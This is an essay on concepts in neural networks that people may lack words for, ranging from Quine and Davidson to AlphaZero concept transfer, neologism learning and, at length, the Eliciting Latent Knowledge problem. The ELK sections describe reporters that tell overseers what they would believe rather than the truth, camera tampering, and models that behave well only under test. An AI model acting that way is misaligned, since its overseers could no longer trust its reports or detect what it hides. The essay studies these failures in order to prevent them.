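A machine that learned from its own experience could have concepts that no human language has a word for. People might still be able to learn those concepts, since they learn new ones throughout their lives. It is harder to say whether some concepts could be impossible to translate or teach. Philosophers argued about this long before anyone could look inside a neural network, and they found that translation can fail either because no translation is correct or because too many are.

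### Gavagai

Quine described the second possibility in *Word and Object* (1960). He imagined a linguist among people whose language no outsider has learned. A rabbit runs past, a speaker says "gavagai", and the linguist writes down "rabbit". But whenever a rabbit is present, so are undetached parts of a rabbit and a brief stage in a rabbit's life, and anyone who points at the animal also points at these.

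The linguist could point at the rabbit's ear, then at its foot, and ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one. The ear and the foot are different parts of one rabbit, so a "yes" suggests that "gavagai" means "rabbit", but only if the linguist has translated "is the same as" correctly. If that phrase really means "belongs to the same animal as", a speaker who was talking about rabbit parts would also say yes. Quine's conclusion, known as the indeterminacy of translation, is that two conflicting translation manuals could both fit everything the speakers ever say and do, and that no further fact would make one of them right.

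The same problem arises when a researcher finds a variable in a network that is active whenever a picture contains a rabbit. The researcher will probably label it "rabbit", but "undetached rabbit parts" would fit just as well. If both labels fit every possible case equally well, the choice between them makes no practical difference. We should worry instead about a label that fits every case so far but fails later. "Healthy" and "looks healthy to a doctor" may agree throughout a network's training, then differ when a stuck thermometer hides a fever. Unlike Quine's alternatives, these two labels lead to different predictions, so a good enough experiment can distinguish them.

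### Davidson's argument

In his 1974 paper *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, Donald Davidson attacked the popular idea that people with different enough concepts live in different worlds. He asked what it would take for another group to have concepts that we couldn't translate into ours. Their language would have to describe the world successfully, so most of what they said would be true, yet we couldn't translate any of it.

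Davidson thought the idea of a mostly true but untranslatable language made no sense, because we have no grasp of truth in a language apart from translation. He relied on the logician Alfred Tarski, who held that an account of truth for a language has to yield statements such as "'Schnee ist weiß' is true if and only if snow is white". The second half of that statement translates the German sentence. If we couldn't translate any of a group's sentences, we couldn't produce such statements for them, and we would have no basis for saying that most of the sentences were true. We wouldn't even have good reason to think that the group's sounds were a language.

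Davidson also discussed partial failures of translation. Suppose a ketch sails past and a friend says, "Look at that handsome yawl." Both kinds of boat have two masts, but the rear mast is in a different place. Your friend may have misjudged where the mast is, or he may use "yawl" for boats that we call ketches. We choose the interpretation that best fits everything else he says, which requires assuming that he is right about most things. Davidson concluded that there is no clear boundary between having different concepts and having different beliefs, and that we can make sense of either difference only if we agree about much else.

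This doesn't rule out an AI that shares our concepts of electrons, rabbits and hospitals but has nothing that corresponds to "acceptable", and that mismatch would be enough to cause trouble. On Davidson's account, the shared concepts would help us locate the gap. His argument does give us a reason to be careful about calling the gap a difference in concepts, because the AI might just have an unusual belief. But researchers have evidence that Davidson's interpreter lacks. If the friend were a network, they could check whether the variable that leads him to say "yawl" responds to all ketches, which would suggest a different concept, or responds to this one only because the light is poor.

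Davidson's argument might seem even weaker for a machine, which may not need a language. A weather-forecasting network could predict storms so well that we had good reason to think its variables represented something, even if we couldn't translate any of them. Davidson could answer that we judge its success by forecasts of rain and wind, which we do understand, so translation fails only partially. That seems right, but we might still understand a machine's forecasts and nothing else about it.

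Thomas Nagel objected to Davidson in *The View from Nowhere* (1986) that people with a permanent mental age of nine can't come to understand Maxwell's equations or Gödel's theorem. If everyone were like that, those truths would still hold, but nobody could express them. Likewise, other beings could understand truths that we can't. Nagel's example makes it easy to imagine concepts that people can't express, but it doesn't show that any existing machine has them.

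### Xeno-representations

*Xeno-Interpretability* applies this idea to language models. Pierucci and colleagues use M for all the distinctions that a model represents and uses, and H for those that people can adequately relate to concepts they have. The rest are xeno-representations:

X = M \ H

For a concept that people cannot express, Pierucci and colleagues have in mind something like a single feature inside a model that responds to a deceptive promise, a musical phrase that avoids its expected ending, and an exception that changes the meaning of a legal rule. We might label the feature "violated expectation", but the model's distinction could be more exact than that label. A new combination of familiar concepts, such as a mermaid, doesn't count, because we can understand it from what we know of women and fish.

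Whether people can express a concept depends on what counts as an adequate explanation and on who has to understand it. An explanation that is adequate for a physicist may be useless to a child. The paper also applies the term quite broadly. One of its hypothetical examples is a feature that makes words far apart in a text more likely to share a letter. That would be an odd thing for a model to represent, but the description is complete, so the feature belongs in H by the paper's definition.

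The paper's formal argument compares the number of possible properties with the number of possible descriptions, where a property is any set of internal states. A network of only ten units, each either on or off, has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states and therefore 2¹⁰²⁴, or about 10³⁰⁸, properties. With 26 letters and a space, we can write only about 10¹⁴³ descriptions of up to 100 characters, most of them gibberish, so almost all the properties have no description that short. We could still describe any of them by listing the 1,024 states and marking each one yes or no, but for a network of realistic size the list would be too long to write. If the units can take any value in a continuous range, some properties have no finite description at all. There are infinitely many finite descriptions, but a theorem of Georg Cantor's shows that the infinity of properties is larger.

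This argument is valid, but it applies equally to ten light switches, which don't represent anything. Nearly all the properties in its count are arbitrary collections of states. Pierucci and colleagues accept this, and say that only experiments can show which properties a trained model uses.

A real network can't use the properties that the argument proves to be indescribable. A network on a computer is a finite list of numbers and a program that runs them, so everything it computes has a finite description. For example, "Unit 17 in layer 5 is above 0.3" describes a property exactly, even if nobody knows what the property means. People may still lack a description that is short enough to follow and that connects the property to something they understand, but we can't work out how often that happens by counting.

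### Looking for familiar concepts

Networks have many ways to represent things, yet researchers keep finding human concepts such as sentiment, places and grammar. Pierucci and colleagues compare this to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of aliens in such a large universe. Part of their explanation is that most methods, such as probes, start from a human concept. Even when a method finds features without labels, researchers usually judge it by whether people can label the features afterwards.

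This explains why we might have missed unfamiliar concepts, but it isn't evidence that they exist. The familiar results may also just reflect the human writing, instructions and preferences that language models learn from, as the paper acknowledges.

Pierucci and colleagues propose three signs that a feature is a xeno-representation:

- Researchers can find it repeatedly across a defined set of contexts.
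- Changing it has a specific effect on the model's computation or behaviour.
- Attempts to interpret it give weak or unstable results, although the feature itself remains stable.

The second sign matters because a feature can accompany a concept without influencing the network. The paper cites experiments by Menon and colleagues in which features from sparse autoencoders matched interpretable properties of the input but had little effect on what the network computed. To test for an effect, researchers would compare the effects of changing the candidate feature with those of random changes of the same size, using data they hadn't used to find the feature.

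These tests would show that a feature is real and that the model uses it. The third sign is weaker evidence because it depends on how good our interpretation methods are. A feature that nobody can explain this year may turn out to be simple once someone compares the right examples. The paper's examples of xeno-representations are hypothetical.

There is some evidence that training can move machines away from human language. Pierucci and colleagues describe experiments in which AI agents had to communicate to complete a task together. Kottur and colleagues found that agents could invent codes that worked almost perfectly but that people found hard to interpret. Lee, Cho and Kiela started with agents that communicated in a human language and rewarded them only for success at the task. The agents could still use each other's messages, but the messages drifted away from ordinary usage. An observer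 of these agents is much like Quine's linguist. These results don't show that the agents had concepts we lack, because an unfamiliar code can carry familiar concepts, as Morse code does.

A machine is more likely to develop unfamiliar concepts in some subjects than in others. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* predicts that even a very advanced AI will have a concept of dogs much like ours, because there may be no better way to tell which animals are dogs. People still use the ancient Greek concept of a dog, although they have replaced most of ancient Greek physics. The essay predicts more divergence in theoretical science and in specialised activities, such as chess, for which people invent concepts as they need them.

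### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

AlphaZero became much stronger at chess than any person by playing against itself. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) found many strong correspondences between AlphaZero's internal representations and human chess concepts. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) looked for concepts that people didn't have, and tried to teach them to some of the world's best players.

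AlphaZero combines a neural network, which suggests moves and evaluates positions, with a search that explores where the moves lead. The researchers took positions from its games in which two versions of AlphaZero, one of them clearly stronger, preferred different moves. For each position they compared the sequence of moves that AlphaZero chose with sequences that it considered and rejected. They assumed that a concept is a direction v in the network's activations, and that AlphaZero chose its plan because the plan contained more of that concept. They therefore looked for a v for which

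v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ

at every step t. Here z⁺ₜ stands for the activations after t moves of the chosen sequence, and z⁻ₜ for the activations after t moves of a rejected one. If the plan's purpose was to avoid something, the inequality is reversed. Many directions can satisfy these conditions, so the method favours those with few non-zero entries.

The researchers checked the method on concepts that people had already labelled. The preprint *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) reports that the directions the method found gave the right answer in 76–100% of new cases, depending on the type of concept. Strengthening a concept's direction in the network also helped AlphaZero solve puzzles that required that concept.

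The search produced many directions, so the researchers filtered them in two ways. To test whether a concept could be taught, they collected positions that illustrated it. They then took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of these positions, trained it on some of them, and tested it on the rest. It improved much more than it did after training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This step eliminated 97.6% of the directions.

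The other filter was for novelty. The researchers ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games through the network. The activations from AlphaZero's games varied in more independent directions (8,269 compared with 7,857 in one late layer), which suggested that its games contained something extra. For each concept, they then tried to reconstruct v from the main directions found in each set of games:

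novelty = error using human games − error using AlphaZero's games

A concept passed only if AlphaZero's games gave the smaller error for every number of directions used. This test removed another 27.1%, leaving fewer than 2% of the original candidates.

This measures novelty indirectly, because it compares the games people play rather than the ideas they have. A plan that grandmasters understood but considered too risky to use would look new. The measure also uses AlphaZero's network to represent the human games, so it can't detect anything in human thinking that AlphaZero doesn't represent.

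Four grandmasters took part: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each worked on three or four concepts, which varied by player. They first tried to solve four puzzles for each concept, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

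| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25% to 47%. Of the 13 concepts, scores rose on eight, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop elsewhere, to provoke the opponent into pushing a pawn in front of his king, and then brought it back to the grandmaster's square. This seemingly pointless detour allows White, several moves later, to give up the queen, worth nine points, for a knight and a bishop, worth six together. White is then better because the pawn move has exposed the opponent's king, and would be lost if the pawn had not moved. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles beforehand and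 two of four afterwards.

The study is still modest evidence that people learned new concepts. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. But the numbers of concepts on which scores rose and fell imply a standard error of at least 0.3, so the result is less certain than reported, though still unlikely to be chance. The new puzzles may also have been easier, and the grandmasters may have learned only that AlphaZero tends to play surprising moves. Schut and colleagues think the second explanation is less likely for players who already look for such moves routinely. Training some grandmasters on unrelated AlphaZero puzzles would have tested it, just as random positions provided a comparison for the networks.

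How new the concepts were is also debatable. Each part of the plan with the bishop has a name in ordinary chess language, and we can explain the whole plan in a few sentences. Schut and colleagues argue that the combination was new and that their descriptions may not capture all of AlphaZero's concept. The players called some of the ideas "something new" and "not natural".

Some concepts proved harder to learn. In one, AlphaZero gained space on the board instead of winning back material it had lost. A grandmaster found the right move in one puzzle before studying this concept, but not in another puzzle afterwards. The preprint suggests that the concept may be inherently difficult or need more examples.

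The teachability filter also limits what we can learn from the study about concepts that people can't grasp. Many of the directions it rejected probably represented familiar concepts or applied to only one position. But it would also have rejected any concept that even another version of AlphaZero couldn't learn from examples. The grandmasters therefore saw only the concepts most likely to be teachable.

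### New words

Grandmasters can learn from puzzles because they have spent their lives studying chess positions. In most subjects, people would need to talk about a machine's concepts. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) argues that we should invent words for them. When researchers found a unit in a network that responded to the mood of a text, they called it a "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would give it a new name, such as sentiment_M, as a reminder that it may differ from what people mean by sentiment.

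They consider the objection that existing words are enough, because we can describe anything if we use enough of them. They accept that we may be able to describe any concept, but say that the description could be long and cumbersome. If English had no word for "house", we could explain the idea every time we needed it, but it would be much harder to arrive at "houseboat" or "courthouse". A new word also has to be general enough to be useful, which a word for the exact arrangement of the chairs around one table would not be.

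Hewitt and colleagues also argue that the gap is more likely to widen than to close once machines outperform people, since we don't yet know how to do what such machines can do. Evidence on whether networks converge is mixed, and much of it compares networks with one another rather than with people.

The researchers give a language model a new word by adding an entry to its vocabulary and adjusting only that word's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it, using examples of the responses the word should produce. The rest of the model stays the same, so it behaves exactly as before when nobody uses the word.

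In one experiment, researchers asked the language model Gemma to guess a number from 1 to 9. It nearly always chose 5 or 7, so even after 100 guesses it had only about a 20% chance of finding a number picked at random. A new word meaning roughly "diverse" made its guesses much more varied. The researchers also tried to learn one of Gemma's own concepts by having it score its responses, then training a word, good_M, on the ones it scored highest. Answers requested as "extremely good_M" scored 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 for "extremely not good_M". This difference is small, but when asked for a recipe that was extremely good_M, Gemma wrote an effusive one, and when asked for the opposite, it refused to give a recipe.

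Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tested the method more thoroughly on a small version of Gemma. They trained words for seven kinds of response, including short answers, flattery and deliberately wrong answers. They measured how far each word moved the model from its usual behaviour towards the training examples:

(result with the new word − usual result) / (result in the examples − usual result)

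For instance, Gemma's answers normally averaged 42.9 sentences, while the example single-sentence answers averaged 1.2. The new word closed 98% of that gap, bringing answers down to about two sentences. The seven words closed 92% of the gap on average, although the word for long answers closed only 36%.

The researchers then asked Gemma what the new words meant. It had seen examples of each kind of response but no definitions. Its description of the word trained on wrong answers included the phrase "a digital shrug". To test the descriptions, the researchers put each one into the prompt in place of the new word and checked whether Gemma behaved the same way. The descriptions closed 83% of the gap on average, but the one for a word that made Gemma use "like" more often closed only 32%.

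One of Gemma's synonyms for the single-sentence word was "lack". People wouldn't connect "lack" with brevity, but when the researchers asked for "a lack answer", the average length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The word also cut the median length from 37 sentences to 4 in Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger model that they hadn't trained. The researchers call such words machine-only synonyms. This is a small real example of two models sharing an association that people don't have. But the concept behind it is just brevity, and the researchers could explain it as soon as they noticed it.

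The test of swapping in a description is a practical version of the linguist's task and has a similar limit. A description passes if it produces the right behaviour on the test questions, so two descriptions that differ only in untested situations can both pass. The researchers also chose most of the concepts themselves, so the experiments mainly show that people can teach a model human concepts and get a description of them back. Automatic methods that turn activations into text have a harder task, because nobody knows the correct description in advance.

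In a later experiment, Hewitt and colleagues trained a word for responses to which a stronger Gemini model assigns higher probability, a concept that no person would naturally have. They report that they could combine this word with words for shorter and more numerical responses, whereas a few examples in the prompt generally failed to convey the concept to the model.

### Concepts we lack and concepts we can't learn

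That last concept is easy to define, and a computer can easily measure it, but a person reading two responses would struggle to say which one Gemini assigns a higher probability. People can therefore express a concept without being able to recognise it or think with it. Conversely, a grandmaster may learn to recognise AlphaZero's plans without being able to define what they have in common.

Showing that people can't learn a concept is much harder than showing that they lack it. Russian has separate basic words for light blue and dark blue, and an English speaker can learn the distinction in minutes. A physicist sent back to the year 500 would struggle to explain electronics, but people then had the same kind of brain as we do, and some of them could presumably have understood it after years of teaching. AlphaZero's concepts seem to fall between these two in difficulty. The study suggests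 that AlphaZero combined chess ideas in ways that top players didn't, and that the players could learn some of these combinations from a few examples.

People might be unable to grasp a concept because it depends on thousands of variables at once, or because its definition has more exceptions than anyone could remember. They might still be able to use it through a machine. Suppose factor 112, the machine's measure of a slow process in the gut, joints and skin, were like this. A doctor could treat a high reading as a warning, just as she uses an instrument to detect radiation she can't see. But if the machine's forecasts didn't settle whether lowering factor 112 would be good for the patient, she couldn't tell either, because she wouldn't understand what she was changing.

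Nobody has shown that a trained network uses a concept that people are unable to learn. If people fail to learn a concept, that is weak evidence that they can't, since they may have needed more time or a better teacher. The evidence would be stronger if other networks learned the concept from a set of examples and used it successfully in new cases, while experts who studied the same examples for as long as they liked made no progress. Schut and colleagues tested both networks and experts, but they gave each grandmaster only four puzzles to study per concept, which is too few to show whether a concept is impossible for people to learn or just difficult.

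## Can a model be trained to report what it knows in human terms?

Developers could train a machine to answer questions in human concepts, instead of teaching people the machine's concepts as Schut and colleagues did with the grandmasters. But developers can only reward answers that look right to them, and an answer can look right without being what the machine's own model implies. The Alignment Research Center, which works on the theory of AI alignment, calls this problem eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) introduced it with a story about a diamond in a vault.

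### The vault

A machine guards the diamond by operating a building full of sensors and traps. It uses a predictor, a network that takes recent camera images and a proposed sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. People watch some of these predicted videos and judge whether the outcome looks good. The machine then searches for actions whose predicted videos people would approve of.

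A plan can look good on camera without protecting the diamond. It might let a robber swap the diamond for a fake, or put a picture of the room in front of the lens. Extra cameras would help until the search found a plan that looked good on all of them. But the predictor could hardly predict that the camera would still show a diamond after a robbery unless something inside it represented what happened to the camera. If people could ask the predictor whether the diamond was still in the room, they could reject such plans.

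Developers therefore add a reporter, a second output that answers questions using the predictor's internal computation. They train it on cases that people can judge confidently, such as clumsy robberies in full view, and hope it will also answer correctly in harder cases.

To work out what the reporter might learn, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the person both reason with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a diagram of variables in which arrows show what each variable directly depends on. The person's net has a variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "in the vault" and "in a robber's pack". The predictor's net might have a variable for every point in space, recording what is there. One possible reporter, called a direct translator, could search those points for the diamond and convert its position into the person's terms. Another, called a human simulator,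 could take only the predicted video and the actions and answer with what a person would conclude from them.

Here is how the two would answer the question "Is the diamond still in the room?":

| What the robber does | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails to get in | The diamond | Yes | Yes |
| Takes the diamond in full view | An empty stand | No | No |
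| Puts up a crude picture and takes the diamond | An obvious picture | No | No |
| Puts up a perfect picture and takes the diamond | What looks like the diamond | No | Yes |

Training can include only the first three cases, because people would label the fourth one wrongly. Both reporters get a perfect score on those three, so the score does not favor the direct translator. If people mislabel 2% of the training cases, the human simulator can score higher than the direct translator, because it copies their mistakes.

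Christiano and colleagues consider only questions with a clear answer, such as whether a diamond in a robber's pack has left the vault. They set aside borderline cases, such as whether a diamond can be made of carbon-14.

### Strategies and counterexamples

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" treats the problem as a game between a builder, who proposes a way to train the reporter, and a breaker, who describes a situation in which it would fail. The situation only has to be possible, not likely. The paper sets this strict standard because a method that works on today's systems could fail soon after systems become able to outwit people, leaving little time to find another.

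One strategy is to get better labels. A person operates the vault, tries to fool the other people watching, and then records what happened. Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator exploits number 9, while an observer checks numbers 12, 17 and 90 and finds nothing wrong. A reporter that simulates the observer will give some wrong answers in training. But a reporter could simulate an ideal observer who checks all 100. It would pass every test the operator could devise, then fail when the machine exploited a weakness that depends on physics no person knows.

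The builder could use AI assistants to teach people the physics. The breaker replies that training a network to predict something may take much less computing power than teaching people to understand it. For example, a network might predict how proteins fold long before anyone could explain why they fold that way. So with the same computing power, the predictor could still have learned things that people and their assistants hadn't.

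As a last resort, people could replace their own model with the best predictive model they can find within the budget. Ontology mismatch then becomes the main obstacle, because the best model may contain no variable for "diamond" or "robber". Someone who adopted it could predict every image and still be unable to say whether the diamond was in the room.

Another strategy is to penalise complicated reporters. A human simulator has to include a model of how people reason, while a direct translator needs only rules for finding each human concept in the predictor. If the predictor represents the world as solid objects, those rules might be short. Suppose they take up 1 megabyte and a model of a person takes up 10. The direct translator then gets the smaller penalty. But if the predictor represents the world as fields, the rules have to define atoms in terms of fields, molecules in terms of atoms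 and diamonds in terms of molecules. If they now take up 50 megabytes, the human simulator gets the smaller penalty.

Severe ontology mismatch makes ELK harder because the translation gets longer as the two ontologies diverge, while simulating a person is equally hard whatever the predictor is like. The Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* adds that each human concept might depend on a large part of an enormous predictor. Translation would then be slow as well as complicated, so penalising slow reporters could also favour the human simulator.

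A third strategy uses the order of the predictor's computation. The predictor has to compute that the robber takes the diamond before it can finish predicting what the camera will show afterwards. A human simulator needs the finished video, so the builder penalises reporters for relying on late stages of the computation. The breaker imagines a robber who first tampers with the camera so that nobody could ever notice a theft, and only then decides whether to steal. After the tampering, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but whether it will be safe is still undecided. A reporter that gives the answer people will believe can therefore finish earlier than one that reports what happens to the diamond, so the penalty favours the human simulator.

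These counterexamples show that the strategies offer no guarantee, but a real network might not learn to simulate people. Christiano and colleagues thought it unlikely that an AI's thinking would differ from ours as neatly as thinking in fields differs from thinking in solid objects. They worried more about messy mismatches, in which much of the machine's thinking wouldn't resemble concepts at all. They were also very uncertain how much of ELK's remaining difficulty came from matching the two ontologies, and mentioned both 50% and 5% as possibilities.

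### The prize

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center offered prizes of $5,000 to $50,000 for strategies that survived all its known counterexamples. According to its *ELK prize results*, the Center received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, a total of $274,000. A proposal could win without solving ELK. It usually won because the Center had to make a new assumption about the world to defeat it.

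One winner proposed that a reporter's answers should change smoothly. In a hypothetical series of robberies, a screen goes up in front of the camera in one second, then half a second, then a quarter, until it goes up between two frames and never appears on the video. A direct translator would answer "stolen" every time, while a human simulator would switch abruptly to "safe" once the screen went up too fast to see. Developers could therefore penalise a reporter whose answer changes a lot when the predictor's internal state changes only a little. The counterexample is a predictor that stores its beliefs in something like sentences. Adding "not" to a sentence is a small change that reverses its meaning, so an accurate translator would also have to change its answer abruptly.

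Other winners suggested training a series of reporters for gradually more capable predictors. Direct translation might be the easiest method for the simplest predictor, and each later reporter would need only a small adjustment. Many machine learning researchers similarly hope that a model trained to be honest early on will stay honest. The Center objected that a predictor might acquire a second, very different way of modelling the world, with no useful intermediate steps between the two. Such a change would be an ontological crisis during training. The reporter would then need a whole new translation, and simulating a person might be easier.

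### The normal reason for a picture

Later in 2022, the Alignment Research Center turned to a strategy that might not require a translation. Its *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes starting with examples in which the diamond appears on camera because it really is in the vault. Researchers would look for an explanation, in terms of the predictor's weights, of why it predicts images of a diamond in these cases. When it predicts such images in a new case, they would check whether the same explanation applies.

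For example, the usual explanation for why images of a diamond match from frame to frame might be that light keeps reflecting off a stable arrangement of atoms. If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, the arrangement of atoms changes, and the images now match because the robber copied the diamond's appearance.

More generally, let f(x) be some property of the model's output for an input x, such as how strongly it predicts that the diamond will appear. On the training examples, f varies around its average, E[f]. For a new input x*, the aim is to find out how much of the difference

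f(x*) − E[f]

comes from the mechanisms that explain the variation in training, and how much comes from something new. This is called mechanistic anomaly detection. Ordinary anomaly detection looks for unusual inputs, whereas this method looks for unusual processing, which an ordinary-looking input can also cause.

This approach is attractive because nobody has to find "diamond" among the predictor's variables. The training examples identify the diamond as whatever normally produces the images. However, the Center had no precise definition of an explanation. It hoped to develop a mathematics of heuristic arguments, which would be weaker than proofs but still explain a network's behaviour.

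In 2025, a former researcher at the Center described several obstacles, including false alarms. Suppose a robber sends a swarm of tiny robots, which never appeared in training, and the machine shoots them down as they carry the diamond towards the door. The diamond is safe, but for a new reason. A method strict enough to detect a tampered camera might also flag this rescue, or even a burglary with an unfamiliar drill.

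The Center's proposed remedy looks for inconsistent images, which incomplete tampering tends to produce. If a machine has fooled two cameras and we delete half of its actions from the predictor's input, one camera may show the diamond while the other shows an empty stand. Deleting half of a genuine defence may let the robber take the diamond, but both cameras will then show an empty stand. This test fails if the robber is also tampering. If the machine is protecting both cameras from him, deleting half of its actions lets him reach one of them. The images then disagree, and the genuine defence looks like tampering.

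Another obstacle is that some of a network's behaviour has no explanation inside the network. The language model GPT-2 continues "Barack" with "Obama" because of events in the world, and researchers explaining the model have to accept this as a brute fact. But if they could also accept "the model behaves well when asked to" as a brute fact, their explanation would be useless for detecting a model that behaves well only during tests. Nobody had a rule for deciding which facts needed explaining, or an algorithm for finding the explanations. The former researcher understood the team to give its ambitious plans a 10–20% chance of success, but thought the chance was much lower.

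The Alignment Research Center has since changed its plans. Its *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* says that neither this critique nor an earlier overview reflects much of what is now central to its work. The new plan is to monitor a model during training, detect structure as it forms, and use that structure to improve estimates of how the model will behave. Shallow Review's *Heuristic explanations*, an entry in a survey of safety research, describes the immediate goal as estimates that are provably at least as accurate as those from running the model on a sample of inputs. Such estimates would help with rare failures, which a sample may miss, but they wouldn't by themselves show what the model knows about the diamond.

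### An impossibility theorem

Christiano and colleagues argued from examples. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove a general result. They describe the environment with a causal influence diagram, which is a Bayes net with added variables for an agent's decisions and for its utility, the reward it gets in training. Here the decision is an answer to a question about some variable Y, such as whether a patient has a fever. An evaluator marks the answer. The theorem uses these definitions:

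- A distribution σ says how the variables behave in some set of circumstances, such as a ward where the thermometer has jammed. Training covers a set S of distributions but not all the possible ones.
- A policy is a rule for choosing answers from what the agent observes, and an agent is a function that supplies a policy for every distribution. It is robustly capable on S if its policy for every distribution in S earns the highest possible expected reward.
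- An answer y is honest if no other value of Y is more probable in the agent's own model. If o is what the agent observes, this means that P(Y = y | o) ≥ P(Y = y′ | o) for every y′, where P is the agent's own probability.
- An evaluation simulator is an agent that answers with the evaluator's best guess. A human simulator is an evaluation simulator whose evaluator is a person.
- A training strategy consists of a reward that depends only on what the developers can observe, a way of collecting data, and a learning algorithm. It is indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it may produce either.

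Suppose an answer earns 1 if it matches the evaluator's best guess and 0 otherwise. Suppose also that the evaluator never makes a mistake on S, but does on some distribution outside it. The theorem states that a training strategy indifferent between agents that are robustly capable on S may then produce the evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent.

The proof compares the goal of giving the most probable value of Y with the goal of matching the evaluator. The evaluator makes no mistakes on S, so the same policies are best for both goals there. An agent that tries to match the evaluator everywhere is robustly capable on S, so an indifferent strategy may produce it. This agent repeats any mistake the evaluator makes outside S. A machine that had learned "looks healthy to a doctor" instead of "healthy" would be an example.

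A companion theorem covers evaluators who make mistakes during training. If the agent can predict those mistakes, then in almost all environments that meet two technical conditions, every robustly capable agent is an evaluation simulator. One of the conditions is that the agent's answers don't affect the facts it is asked about. Suppose an agent detects that a thermometer has jammed at 37°C. It gives a 90% probability to a fever and a 95% probability to the doctor concluding that there is none. The honest answer, "fever", earns 0.05 on average, and "no fever" earns 0.95. Unpredictable mistakes are less harmful. If the doctor marks a random 10% of cases wrongly, the honest answer still has the highest expected reward.

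The main theorem establishes what a strategy may produce, but doesn't estimate how likely that is. The result depends mostly on the assumption of indifference. If developers can't rule out any agent that does perfectly in training, they can't rule out an evaluation simulator, which is one of those agents. The broader claim in the abstract is that no training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent. But a learning algorithm might favour direct translation even if it receives feedback only about behaviour, perhaps because translation is simpler for the network to learn. The theorem wouldn't apply to such a strategy, because it wouldn't be indifferent, or to one that examined a network's internal computation and rejected evaluation simulators. In either case, developers would still need evidence that the strategy favoured honesty.

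Friedl and colleagues also assume that the agent and the developers use the same variables, and that every question refers clearly to one of them. The theorem therefore shows that ELK is difficult even without ontology mismatch. With a mismatch, it may be unclear what an honest answer would be. If a doctor asks about asthma and nothing in the machine's model corresponds to it, the machine has no probability for asthma, so the definition doesn't apply.

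*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes to break the tie by training a language model under several levels of oversight and making its answers depend on the level. Users then ask the model to answer as if for an ideal evaluator. The Alignment Research Center had considered similar ideas in its contest and objected that a model could learn to predict how people at each level would mark an answer. Training includes no answers marked by an ideal evaluator, so it doesn't determine what such a model would do when asked to satisfy one. The model might simulate an evaluator who was better than any in training but could still be fooled.

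### Making the answers true

Even if developers could guarantee that the reporter was a translator, which always answers by interpreting the predictor's variables and never by simulating a person, its answers could be misleading. Training would still reward any interpretation that matched people's answers in the training data. In the vault, the translator might match "the diamond is in the room" to the predictor's variable for light from a diamond-shaped object reaching the lens. That interpretation would give the right answer in every training case. But if a robber put a fake in front of the camera, the translator would still say the diamond was in the room, because it would be reporting that variable accurately.

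An extreme version of this reporter would start from the answer people expect and then build an interpretation of the predictor's variables that makes that answer true. This is always possible in principle if the answers are consistent and there are enough variables, much as Putnam could reinterpret "Ann" and "Bo" without making any sentence false. A larger predictor has more variables from which to build such interpretations.

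A short, fixed dictionary that works in thousands of varied cases is unlikely to be this contrived. But when the ontologies are far apart, the correct dictionary may be long too, so a preference for short ones could exclude it. Another option is to train the reporter on interpretability researchers' accounts of what each part of the predictor does, instead of on answers about the vault. The researchers could also trace each variable from when it first appears in training, just as the history of a name helps determine what it refers to. Training would then favor a reporter that follows the predictor's structure, but the reporter would also learn the researchers' mistakes, and they can't yet interpret most of a large network.

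### Probes and quirky models

Experiments on ELK began with attempts to find truth in a network's activations without relying on human labels. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), Collin Burns and colleagues introduced contrast-consistent search. They took a yes-or-no question and made two versions, one ending in "yes" and the other in "no". A probe read the model's activations for each version and gave probabilities p₁ and p₂ that it was true. The researchers trained the probe to minimise

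(p₁ + p₂ − 1)² + min(p₁, p₂)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its opposite. The second stops the probe from giving every statement a probability of 50%. Across six models and ten sets of questions, the probe was on average 4 percentage points more accurate than the models' own answers.

But properties other than truth also fit the formula. If a doctor is sure that a patient is healthy, "the doctor would say yes" is true of one version of the question and false of the other, so a probe for the doctor's opinion also gets a perfect score. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues showed in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* (2023) that arbitrary properties can get a perfect score too. When they added the opinion of a character called Alice to the questions, the method often found her opinion instead of the right answer,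 which is a small-scale version of the human simulator problem.

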